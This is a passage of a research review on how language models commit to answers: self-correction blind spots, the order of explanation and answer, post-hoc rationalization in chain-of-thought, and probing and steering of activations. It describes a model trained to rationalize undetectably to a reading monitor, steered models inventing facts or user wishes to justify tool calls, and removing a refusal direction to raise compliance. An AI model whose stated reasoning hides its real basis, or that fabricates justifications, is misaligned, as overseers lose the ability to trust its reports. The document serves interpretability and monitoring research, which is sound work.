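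*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model's ability to correct an error depends on who seems to have made it. It places identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. If a model recovered from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, it would have a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

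The box game calls for a model to give its own earlier tokens less weight as evidence than a user's, but these models accepted their own errors more readily than a user's. The markers that open each turn give the network the information it needs to tell its own tokens from the user's. When Tsui steered two models' activations towards the state they had when the error came from the user, the models corrected more of their own errors.

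The fine-tuning data may explain this blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the data used to train ordinary chatbots, and the median example in most of the datasets had none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76% on average, even though over 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics and the tests were mostly mathematical.

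Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training. In the short mode of Qwen3-32B, it raised accuracy after an error from 4.5% to 79%, compared with 89% for the long mode. An operator who chooses the short mode to save money, without adding "Wait", also gives up most of the model's ability to recover from a wrong start.

Tsui inserted most of the errors used to measure the blind spot, so it doesn't show how often models could fix their mistakes in practice. When the test used errors that the models had made themselves and placed them in a user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11%. GPT-4 rejected far more, 87%, in the snowballing experiments, where the researchers had already found the suspect claim and asked about it directly.

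Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on problems requiring step-by-step computation. On LogiQA2, which the paper describes as pattern matching, ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher. Models can also notice a mistake and still fail to recover from it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), large models were almost perfect at identifying irrelevant thoughts, but struggled to get back on track when the researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning.

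Cheng, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models to start again after judging a draft to be wrong. This improved accuracy, but not to what the models achieved without seeing a draft. Removing the wrong text may work better than having the model reject it. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns from the history reduced the effect of past mistakes on models without reasoning.

A program could correct a wrong decision token by deleting that token and everything after it, then trying the other choice. It would need a way to detect the mistake, and it would have to make the correction before the user read the reply or an agent acted on it.

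## Answering before explaining compared with explaining before answering

The simplest protection against a wrong first choice is to have the model explain before it answers. Researchers call this order explain-then-predict, and a chain of thought followed by an answer is an example. The reverse order is predict-then-explain, as when a model produces a refusal token and then gives its reasons.

Write x for the prompt, c for the answer and e for the explanation. Each order splits the probability of the whole reply differently:

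answer first: p(c, e | x) = p(c | x) × p(e | x, c)

explanation first: p(c, e | x) = p(e | x) × p(c | x, e)

When the answer c comes first, its probability doesn't depend on the explanation e, so the explanation can describe the decision but can't have helped to produce it. When the explanation comes first, it can influence the answer but may not, because the model can still take the answer straight from the prompt x. One way to guarantee an influence is to hide the prompt when the system picks the answer, so that the answer's probability is p(c | e).

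### Explanations for pairs of sentences

Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, built a system that explains before it answers and compared it with one that answers first. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if two doctors are operating on a patient, the patient may or may not be a man, so the right label for the claim that they are operating on a man is "neutral".

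Camburu collected human explanations for about 570,000 such pairs and used them to train small recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models. In the answer-first system, the network predicted a label and then explained it. In the explanation-first system, one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from that explanation alone. The label-predicting network got 96.83% of labels right when given human explanations, so those explanations usually revealed the label.

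| System | Correct labels | Correct explanations, where the label was right |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | none written |
| Answer first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Adding an explanation after the label barely lowered accuracy, while explaining first lowered it by more than two percentage points. The explanations were much better when they came first, but the order may not be the only reason. Camburu selected the answer-first system for its label accuracy and the others for how well they predicted human explanations. One system also had attention, which let it look back at individual words while writing. Camburu graded explanations for only the first 100 test pairs. The systems labeled about 80 of those correctly, so the 15-point gap between the two systems without attention is a difference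 of roughly a dozen explanations.

Another experiment shows why a correct label is weak evidence of a good explanation. A network given only the second sentence of each pair still got 66% of the labels right, because certain words tend to appear with certain labels. A similar network, trained to write explanations from the second sentence alone, got only about 7% of the explanations right. An answer-first system can use these word associations to choose a label and then write an explanation that doesn't mention them.

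Explaining first makes this harder, but it doesn't guarantee a sound argument. The system with attention predicted the label from the explanation alone, yet Camburu marked about a third of the explanations that led to correct labels as wrong or incomplete. The wording of an explanation can reveal the label even if the argument is bad, for instance when "does not imply" is used for neutral pairs.

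### When explanations are scarce

People can label examples much faster than they can explain them. Suppose a developer has n examples with labels and explanations, and a much larger number m with only labels. An answer-first system can learn to predict labels from all n + m examples. An explanation-first system needs an explanation as input to predict a label, so it can learn from only the n examples that have one.

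Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) measured the effect in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, using Google's T5 language model on Camburu's sentence pairs. They kept all the labels and varied the share of explanations. In the last column, the system wrote its own explanations for every example and then learned to predict labels from them.

| Explanations used | Answer first | Explanation first | Explanation first, self-written explanations |
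|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.81% | 83.87% | 90.16% |
| 30% | 90.81% | 87.12% | 90.21% |
| 100% | 90.81% | 89.22% | 90.34% |

With only a tenth of the human explanations to train on, systems that answered first were seven points more accurate than those that explained first. Training the explain-first system on explanations it had written itself closed most of that gap, and it helped even when human explanations were plentiful. A system trained on human explanations has to predict labels from its own, worse explanations when it is in use, and training on its own explanations removes this mismatch. Most of the disadvantage of explaining first therefore came from the training data rather than the order. This method takes extra time because the system has to write the explanations.

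Jang and Lukasiewicz also found that the answer was easier to predict from answer-first explanations. On one set of common-sense questions, a classifier given only these explanations reached 84% of its accuracy with human explanations, compared with 52% for explanation-first ones. They count this in favour of answering first, but an explanation written to fit a known answer should reveal that answer even if the argument is poor.

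### The two orders in large language models

A large language model can follow either order with a few examples in its prompt, so the shortage of training explanations matters less. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify documents and to quote the passages that supported the label, either after the label or before it. They used 300 items from each of five datasets. These are the percentages of correct labels:

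| Dataset | GPT-4: label first | GPT-4: evidence first | Gemini: label first | Gemini: evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 89.7 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 87.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 79.0 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 87.0 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 83.5 | 78.3 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

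On average, GPT-4 scored about three points higher when it gave the label before the evidence, and Gemini about one point higher. Elbakian and Carton found significant differences for GPT-4 on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, and none for Gemini. GPT-4 did better with the evidence first only on Evidence Inference, and that score covers only 179 of the 300 articles because GPT-4 failed to give a valid quotation for the rest.

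Asking a model to explain its label afterwards might change the label, even though the explanation itself can't. GPT-4 got 73.3% of the HealthFC labels right when its examples contained only labels, and 83.5% when it also had to quote evidence after giving the label. The gain must have come from something other than the quotations it wrote, such as the evidence in its examples.

Accuracy doesn't show which order gives more faithful explanations. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, using 75 models from 13 families. The tasks were Camburu's sentence pairs, common-sense questions with five options, and pairs of sentences where one makes no sense. The researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and ran the model again. If the answer changed, a faithful explanation should mention the new word.

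In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost certain that a description of a man sweeping near a building left open whether he was outdoors. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model became 94% confident that he was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the building's colour.

A model could pass a simple version of this test by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often an explanation mentions inserted words that made no difference. A correlation can combine the two rates, but it also depends on how often insertions change the answer. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the words that mattered and 20% of those that didn't. The correlation is 0.60 if half of the insertions change the answer, but only 0.17 if 1.4% do, which was the rate for the Qwen model on the nonsense sentences.

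Models tend to be more confident in an answer after they have explained it, so the order could affect how often an insertion changes the answer, and therefore the correlation. This makes the two orders harder to compare. Siegel and colleagues' preferred measure avoids the problem by using the two rates directly, across prompts that ask for shorter or longer explanations. It ranges from 0.5 for uninformative mentions to 1 for perfect ones.

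Within each model family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. Explaining before answering typically improved neither accuracy nor faithfulness. However, the faithfulness test checks only whether an explanation mentions what affected the answer, not whether the explanation itself influenced it. Common-sense tasks also give a model little incentive to hide anything. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model trained to sound plausible to people may give a faithful explanation because the most plausible way to solve the problem is also the one that works.

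### Why the task matters

These tasks mostly involve recognising something in the prompt, which a capable model can often do in the forward pass that produces its answer. Multi-step problems are harder to solve that way. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) used only tasks that Qwen3-4B solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it, such as working out a date from a starting date and an offset, or finding the largest island on a grid. GPT-4 also did far better on the questions about primes, senators and flights when it reasoned first.

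Writing an explanation gives the model more computation, but it also gives it a chance to mislead itself. Let p₀ be its accuracy when it answers at once, and q the chance that its explanation is good. Explaining first is more accurate when

q × p(right | good explanation) + (1 − q) × p(right | bad explanation) > p₀

Explaining before answering improves accuracy only if the explanation is good often enough, and the required rate depends partly on how accurate the model is without explaining. GPT-4 got 87.0% of SciFact claims right when it gave the label first, and 94.7% when Elbakian and Carton supplied the evidence that human annotators had marked. If bad evidence reduced its accuracy to 50%, GPT-4 would have to find good evidence more than 83% of the time for quoting first to improve accuracy. If a model instead solves a date problem 20% of the time without reasoning and 95% of the time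 after good reasoning, good reasoning 22% of the time would be enough, even if bad reasoning always led to a wrong answer.

GPT-4's mistakes on SciFact fit this account. When it quoted evidence first, it mislabeled 50 claims. In 30 of those cases, it had found most of the evidence the annotators had marked, and it gave the right label when it was given the annotators' evidence directly. Elbakian and Carton conclude that it had also quoted confusing passages, which led it to the wrong label. This resembles snowballing, except that the early mistake is a badly chosen quotation instead of a false claim.

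### Judges that reason before the verdict

Developers often use a language model as a judge of which of two answers is better. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in this role. For each of 650 questions, a judge compared every pair among six answers twice, with the order of the two answers swapped. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge, but its preference still changed between the two comparisons on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones.

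The judges normally wrote a detailed explanation before the verdict. When Feng and colleagues asked for the verdict alone, most judges became less consistent on both sets. The results varied more on the hard set. Qwen3-30B became 52% less stable there, but a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed as stable or improved.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always picking the longer answer. However, Feng and colleagues found that less consistent models also made more mistakes on two benchmarks with known right answers, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9.

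In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were about ten percentage points more accurate with reasoning, which took less than twice the computation. Adding worked examples to the prompt instead gave modest gains and took more than eight times the computation. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares slightly larger Qwen3 judges and finds that reasoning helps less as models grow, because larger models already judge better without it (a higher p₀ in the inequality above).

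These experiments compare reasoning with no reasoning, rather than the same explanation placed before and after the verdict. They are still relevant to the question of order, because a judge that writes its explanation only after the verdict can't use it to reach that verdict.

A judge can also settle part of the decision in advance. When Feng and colleagues had each judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, self-contradictions on the hard set fell by 16%. Judges seem to contradict themselves partly because they change their criteria from one pair to the next, and writing a new explanation for each pair doesn't prevent this.

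### Reasoning written with the answer known

A text can put the reasoning first even though its writer already knew the answer. Developers have many questions with good answers but far fewer with written solutions. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, a model receives a question and its answer and writes reasoning that leads from one to the other. A student model then trains on the question, the reasoning and the answer, in that order.

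The writer produces the reasoning from p(e | x, c), as in the answer-first order, but the student has to produce it from p(e | x). This is the same kind of mismatch as with the labellers who could see the town archive. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, argue that students learn a direct, confident style with little exploration, which fails when they don't know where the reasoning should end up. They measure the influence of the known answer in three ways:

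- **Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. It ignores words from the question and gives more weight to rare words.
- **Trajectory anchoring** is how much more certain the model is of each next token when it can see the answer. At every step, it is the entropy without the answer minus the entropy with it, averaged over the reasoning.
- **Probabilistic anchoring** is how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer. If a one-token answer has a probability of 1/16 given the question alone and 1/2 after the reasoning, its surprisal (the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability) falls from 4 bits to 1, for a score of 0.75.

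Good reasoning also makes its answer easier to predict, so a high score on the last measure doesn't prove rationalization. For comparison, Peng and colleagues therefore use reasoning that the same model wrote without seeing the answer. Their measure is close to the property that Jang and Lukasiewicz counted as a strength of answer-first explanations.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the overlap in words, but it increased trajectory anchoring, and students trained on the resulting text did worse. Peng and colleagues compare this to a theory in psychology that trying not to think of something requires checking whether one is thinking of it. Their measurements show that the answer had more influence on the writing, but not that this kind of checking was the cause.

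The paper's own method puts a plan between the answer and the reasoning. The model first writes a skeleton, in which each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description without specific values, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. All three kinds of anchoring fell, even though the model can still see the answer at both stages.

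Models given these instructions only in a prompt sometimes left out tags or put details of the answer into the skeleton. Peng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a teacher model to follow the format and trained the student on its output, so the student also learned to write a skeleton before reasoning. Students trained this way scored up to 10 points higher on benchmarks than students trained on text from models told to hide the answer.

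### A model trained to rationalize

To test ways of detecting post-hoc reasoning, Liu and colleagues trained a model to produce it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, OLMo 3, on 5,000 examples of each task and added the correct answer to every prompt. They also trained a control model on the same examples without the added answers. Both models learned to write the same correct reasoning, so a monitor who reads only the reasoning would have little chance of telling them apart.

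Liu and colleagues instead measure how the probability of the model's answer changes when they interfere with the reasoning. Their main measure for post-hoc reasoning, Necessity, compares the probability after the model's own reasoning, p₁, with the probability when they tell it not to reason, p₂:

Necessity = (ln p₁ − ln p₂) / −(ln p₁ + ln p₂)

If p₁ is 0.90 and p₂ is 0.01, Necessity is 0.96, so the model needs its reasoning. If both are 0.90, Necessity is 0. But the logarithms exaggerate small differences between high probabilities, so a single score can mislead. With p₁ at 0.99 and p₂ at 0.90, Necessity is 0.83, although the model would give the same answer nine times out of ten without reasoning. Liu and colleagues compare the scores at each stage of fine-tuning with those from before fine-tuning.

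Liu and colleagues use two other measures to distinguish post-hoc reasoning from other problems. One replaces the reasoning with equally long text about an unrelated task, to test whether the content of the reasoning matters. The other rewords the reasoning, which should make the answer less probable only if the model has hidden information in its choice of words. Together, the measures identified the post-hoc model and distinguished it from models trained to encode their reasoning or to write irrelevant text. The signs appeared at different rates during training, so they recommend testing repeatedly rather than once.

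Low Necessity is normal on an easy task, because a model can write honest reasoning that it didn't need. That is one reason to test on problems the model can't solve without reasoning. Necessity also doesn't show whether the model used its reasoning. A model with the answer in its prompt could still work through the problem and take its answer from the last line of that reasoning. A tester could check this by editing a step in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes, as in the test for written plans.

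## Decisions formed inside the model before it writes

A model may decide early even if it states its answer only after reasoning, because its activations may already favour one answer. Models do prepare some text in advance. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) mentions analyses in which a model selected a rhyme word before writing the line leading up to it. If a model also selects its answer in advance, its reasoning may be a post-hoc rationalization. To test for this, researchers read the activations and then change them.

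### Reading and changing activations

A probe reads them. To build a simple one, researchers record a model's activations at the end of many yes-or-no questions, let the model reason and answer, and sort the recordings by the answer it gave. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

w = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"

For a new question, the probe measures the cosine similarity between the activations and w, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before a "yes" and (1, 2) before a "no". Then w is (2, −1). If a new question's activations are (2.5, 1), their cosine similarity with w is 0.66, so the probe predicts "yes".

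The usual score for a probe is its AUC (or AUROC), the chance that it gives a higher reading to a random question the model will answer "yes" than to a random question the model will answer "no". A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probe predicts the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) also separates the model's answer from the correct one, defining commitment as the point at which the model's own preference among the possible answers becomes stable.

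A good probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of w while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + α × w

Setting α to −2 moves the activations in the example from (2.5, 1) to (−1.5, 3) and lowers their similarity to w to −0.80. If the model now answers "no", the direction has some causal influence. But any large enough push can disrupt a network, so researchers also need to test whether an equally large push in an unrelated direction, such as (1, 2), which is at right angles to w, changes the answer.

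### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues did both with five ordinary chat models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The four tasks were to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible. They took the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning.

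They also tested how much the answer depended on the reasoning. For 50 questions that a model had answered correctly, they replaced its reasoning with dots, or with an edited version that implied the opposite answer. These are the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
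|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most. On the other four models, its AUC for that task was only 0.69 to 0.78. We would expect this if the model works out those answers while it writes.

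On anachronisms, the model hardly needed its reasoning, but it usually changed its answer when the reasoning pointed to the other one. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly". The sports results are harder to reconcile with an early decision. The probe could predict the final answer very well before the reasoning, yet half of the answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning. Such a large change was unusual, since in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the dots changed at most 20% of the answers.

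In every combination, steering along w flipped answers more often than steering at right angles to it. The gap was widest in the two largest models, which random pushes affected less. Some steered models invented premises to fit the new answer. One had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw implausible, but when steered it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Others kept their premises but contradicted them. One restated that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that "limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

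Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises are evidence against a general breakdown, because a broken model wouldn't produce falsehoods that support its conclusion. They also argue that the non sequiturs show that steering doesn't work only by changing the written reasoning. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, a judge model found only invented premises in 47, only non sequiturs in 40, and both faults in 108. Having both faults looks more like a breakdown, and the share of such answers grew with the strength of the steering.

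Cox and colleagues computed w from activations before the reasoning but added it at every later token, including those that state the answer. They acknowledge that this may have biased the final answer directly instead of changing an earlier belief.

These models had no special training in reasoning. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronisms task, and steering had a negligible effect on all four tasks. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on its written reasoning.

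### Decisions to use a tool

Other reasoning models do show early signs of a decision when the choice is an action. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), two reasoning models with 4 and 9 billion parameters chose whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. On two benchmarks, a probe predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 before the first reasoning token. The prediction got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end.

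The early and late predictions agreed on more than 80% of the questions. On the rest, either the model changed its decision while reasoning or the early probe was wrong.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models on 100 held-out questions for each entry below. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting:

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call removed | Tool call added |
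|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they used a direction of similar size taken from true-or-false logic problems. It flipped no decisions at all.

In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool didn't fit the request, but argued for using it anyway and set the volume to 100. Two judge models sorted the steered replies by how they differed from the originals. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B add a tool call. In 53 of these, the model made up a fact, a default value or a user's wish. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it.

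Removing a tool call, by contrast, usually made the reasoning longer and more hesitant. For example, a model that had been about to search for a salon in Pleasanton began to treat the lack of a named state as a possible problem. In some cases the decision stayed the same. When asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, the model hesitated for much longer than before and then made the same call.

Steering flipped Qwen3-4B's decisions less often when its reasoning was switched off, at rates between 18% and 29%. If the decision were final before the reasoning began, reasoning should not make it easier to overturn. Reasoning probably did so because Esakkiraja and colleagues, like Cox and colleagues, kept adding the vector while the model wrote, so in a longer text there were more steps at which it could change the decision. Their results are good evidence that adding the vector influences tool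 use, but weaker evidence that the model's state before reasoning determines it.

### Refusals

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for early decisions about whether to refuse. They gave four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters thousands of harmful requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them. A probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the final reply would be a refusal, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. When harmful and harmless requests were pooled, the probe scored between 0.90 and 0.97, while a classifier given only the first word did little better than chance, at 0.50 to 0.60. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply just before the model began to write.

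To find out what the reasoning added, researchers cut it off at different points and sampled eight replies from each. By 20% of the way through, replies from the same point nearly always agreed. Disagreement, scored from 0 when all the replies match to 1 when they split evenly, was below 0.2 for every model. Replies that go the same way 95% of the time would score about 0.19.

Agreement at one point doesn't show that the outcome stayed the same afterwards. A model could refuse every time at 20% and comply every time at 100%, and the measure would be 0 at both points. Comparing outcomes with and without reasoning is a more direct test. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Reasoning changed the rest, but no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three complied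 more overall, and the fourth refused more.

Ri and colleagues also looked for places where the reasoning swung between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. Only 15% to 34% of the reasoning traces contained such a swing. They sampled 100 replies from before and after each swing, and between 71% and 92% of the swings made no significant difference to the outcome. Most came when at least 95% of the replies already went one way. When a swing did change the outcome, it nearly always did so in the direction the text suggested.

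### When the opening sentence decides

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), the reasoning has a larger role. The study used 1,946 requests, some of them borderline, and sampled five reasoning traces for each request and five replies for each trace. In all four models tested, replies that followed the same trace varied much less than replies to the same request. So for some requests, whether the model refused depended on which reasoning it happened to write.

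If a model refuses a prompt in one run and complies with it in another, it can't have fully decided which to do before writing. The same prompt always produces the same activations before the first token is sampled, apart from tiny numerical differences, so those activations can have determined only the probability of refusal.

For 32 such requests, Yamaguchi and colleagues restarted the reasoning after each sentence to see when the outcome settled. It settled gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but one sentence was often enough to settle it in a Llama model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. When asked how to commit identity theft, the Llama model almost always complied if its reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and always refused if it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". A second model trained on DeepSeek-R1's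 outputs showed much the same pattern, so both may have learned it from DeepSeek-R1.

In effect, the opening sentence worked as a decision token, though nobody had designed it to. This fits Ri and colleagues' results, since the opening sentence usually comes within the first 20% of the reasoning. Refusal in these models also doesn't depend on one easily removed direction, since deleting the refusal direction from the activations made them more compliant, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and somewhat weakened their other abilities.

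### Where the answer settles

When a question has a definite answer, researchers can track a model's decision as it reasons. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways: by using a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by asking another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

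On MMLU, which has mostly factual multiple-choice questions, the first two methods did well from the start, while the text revealed the answer only later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, in which a model keeps deliberating in writing after it has become confident. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between how fast the probe and the text reader improved was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two gaps differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227.

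How hard a question is depends on the model. On MMLU, answers were readable earlier in larger models of the DeepSeek-R1 family, probably because those models had memorised more of the facts. *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's own summary of the study, reports that replies in which the probe was highly confident contained half as many turning points, such as "wait", as other replies. But a particular "wait" didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's reading. Goodfire adds that calling reasoning "performative" doesn't imply deception, and that it can be rational for a confident model to keep reasoning if only accuracy counts.

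How often reasoning changes the answer depends heavily on the task. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence. The table gives the share of questions on which the answer never changed, ignoring brief flips:

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 96.1% |
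| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 97.3% |
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 14.6% |

In mathematics, about four fifths of the answers changed at least once. Choosing a tool differs so much from this that a developer can learn little about any one task from an average over all of them.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) reports a similar split for accuracy. On algebra word problems, reasoning raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 29% to 48%. On questions about everyday physical tasks, Mistral-7B got 80.4% right without reasoning and 79.6% with it. When a model was confident before reasoning, its answer tended to stay right or stay wrong, while its less confident answers changed more easily. When confident, Mistral-7B also wrote shorter reasoning, with more about its favoured answer and less about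 the alternatives.

Even where reasoning changes the answer, much of the text may come after the change. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) kept only traces where the model was wrong without reasoning and its confidence rose substantially with it. They measured the model's confidence after each sentence and located the largest jump. For GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics, that jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. It came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the benchmark, and only 13% to 23% of the way through for a Gemma 4 model.

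Scalena and colleagues then changed a share of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on the AIME competition problems:

| Numbers changed | Same answer, errors before the jump | Same answer, errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven. When the early part contained errors, everything after it was removed, so the model had no later steps to use. When the later part contained errors, the model still had the correct early part. The later text also had some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

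Researchers can also identify the last change only in hindsight. Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 tokens after its last change of answer, and Datta and colleagues regard these as mostly redundant. But if a model checks ten solutions and finds a mistake in one, the other nine checks come after the last change and look redundant, even though there was no way to tell beforehand which solution had the mistake. Stopping early therefore lowers accuracy, though only slightly here. When a probe decided when to stop, Qwen3-4B wrote about 500 fewer tokens per question and its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

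This delay between settling an answer and stating it may explain a result that seems to conflict with the others. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared whether the activations favoured the right answer with whether the text had stated it, at each step in nine models. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more, whereas Cox and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues found the clearest early answers where reasoning was needed least. But the studies measure different things. A model can need the first half of its reasoning to find the answer and then write a long second half before stating it. It would do badly without reasoning, but its activations would still favour the answer many steps before its text stated it.

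Li and colleagues' measure is also lenient, since it counts a model as committed once the right answer reaches a probability of 0.3, even if another answer is more likely. They got similar results with cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.5.

### A predictable answer need not be a settled one

A probe can have a high AUC even when the reasoning affects the model's decisions. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests. For 900 of them the right response is obvious, and the model always gives it. For the other 100, the outcome depends on the reasoning and could go either way. A probe that predicts the obvious cases perfectly and guesses the rest will be right about 950 times, or 95% of the time.

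Ri and colleagues similarly note that some prompts are clear enough that an early readout is not a sign of failure. For example, a request for bomb instructions should lead to a refusal however long the model reasons. Their probes had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on refusals and on compliant replies) of 76% to 88%, so a fair number of cases could still have been undecided.

The model may also need its written reasoning to reach an answer that we can already predict. In one of Cox and colleagues' test sentences, a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone. Once the activations represent something out of place, we can predict the answer, but the model might still reach it by writing that the iPhone came decades later. Cox and colleagues accept part of this, since they think their probes detect general concepts such as "impossible" rather than a stored answer. The probes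 alone couldn't have shown that the reasoning was unnecessary, and the evidence for that comes from replacing the reasoning with dots.

Within a reasoning trace, a probe may detect the next word instead of the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. Using activations from just before a model named a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that candidate and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing. A probe for the answer stated in the conclusion did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model stated it, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before.

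The probe could have been too weak to find a decision that was there. To test this, Han and colleagues planted an artificial signal for the final answer at the same positions, and the probe detected it even when the signal was at a tenth of its full strength. The probe could still be too weak in ways this test didn't cover.

On these puzzles the model solved 98.7% of the problems, although a probe at the end of the prompt could not detect the answer. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance when it had to answer immediately and got 51% right after reasoning. If either model made a decision before it wrote, that decision did little to help it answer correctly.

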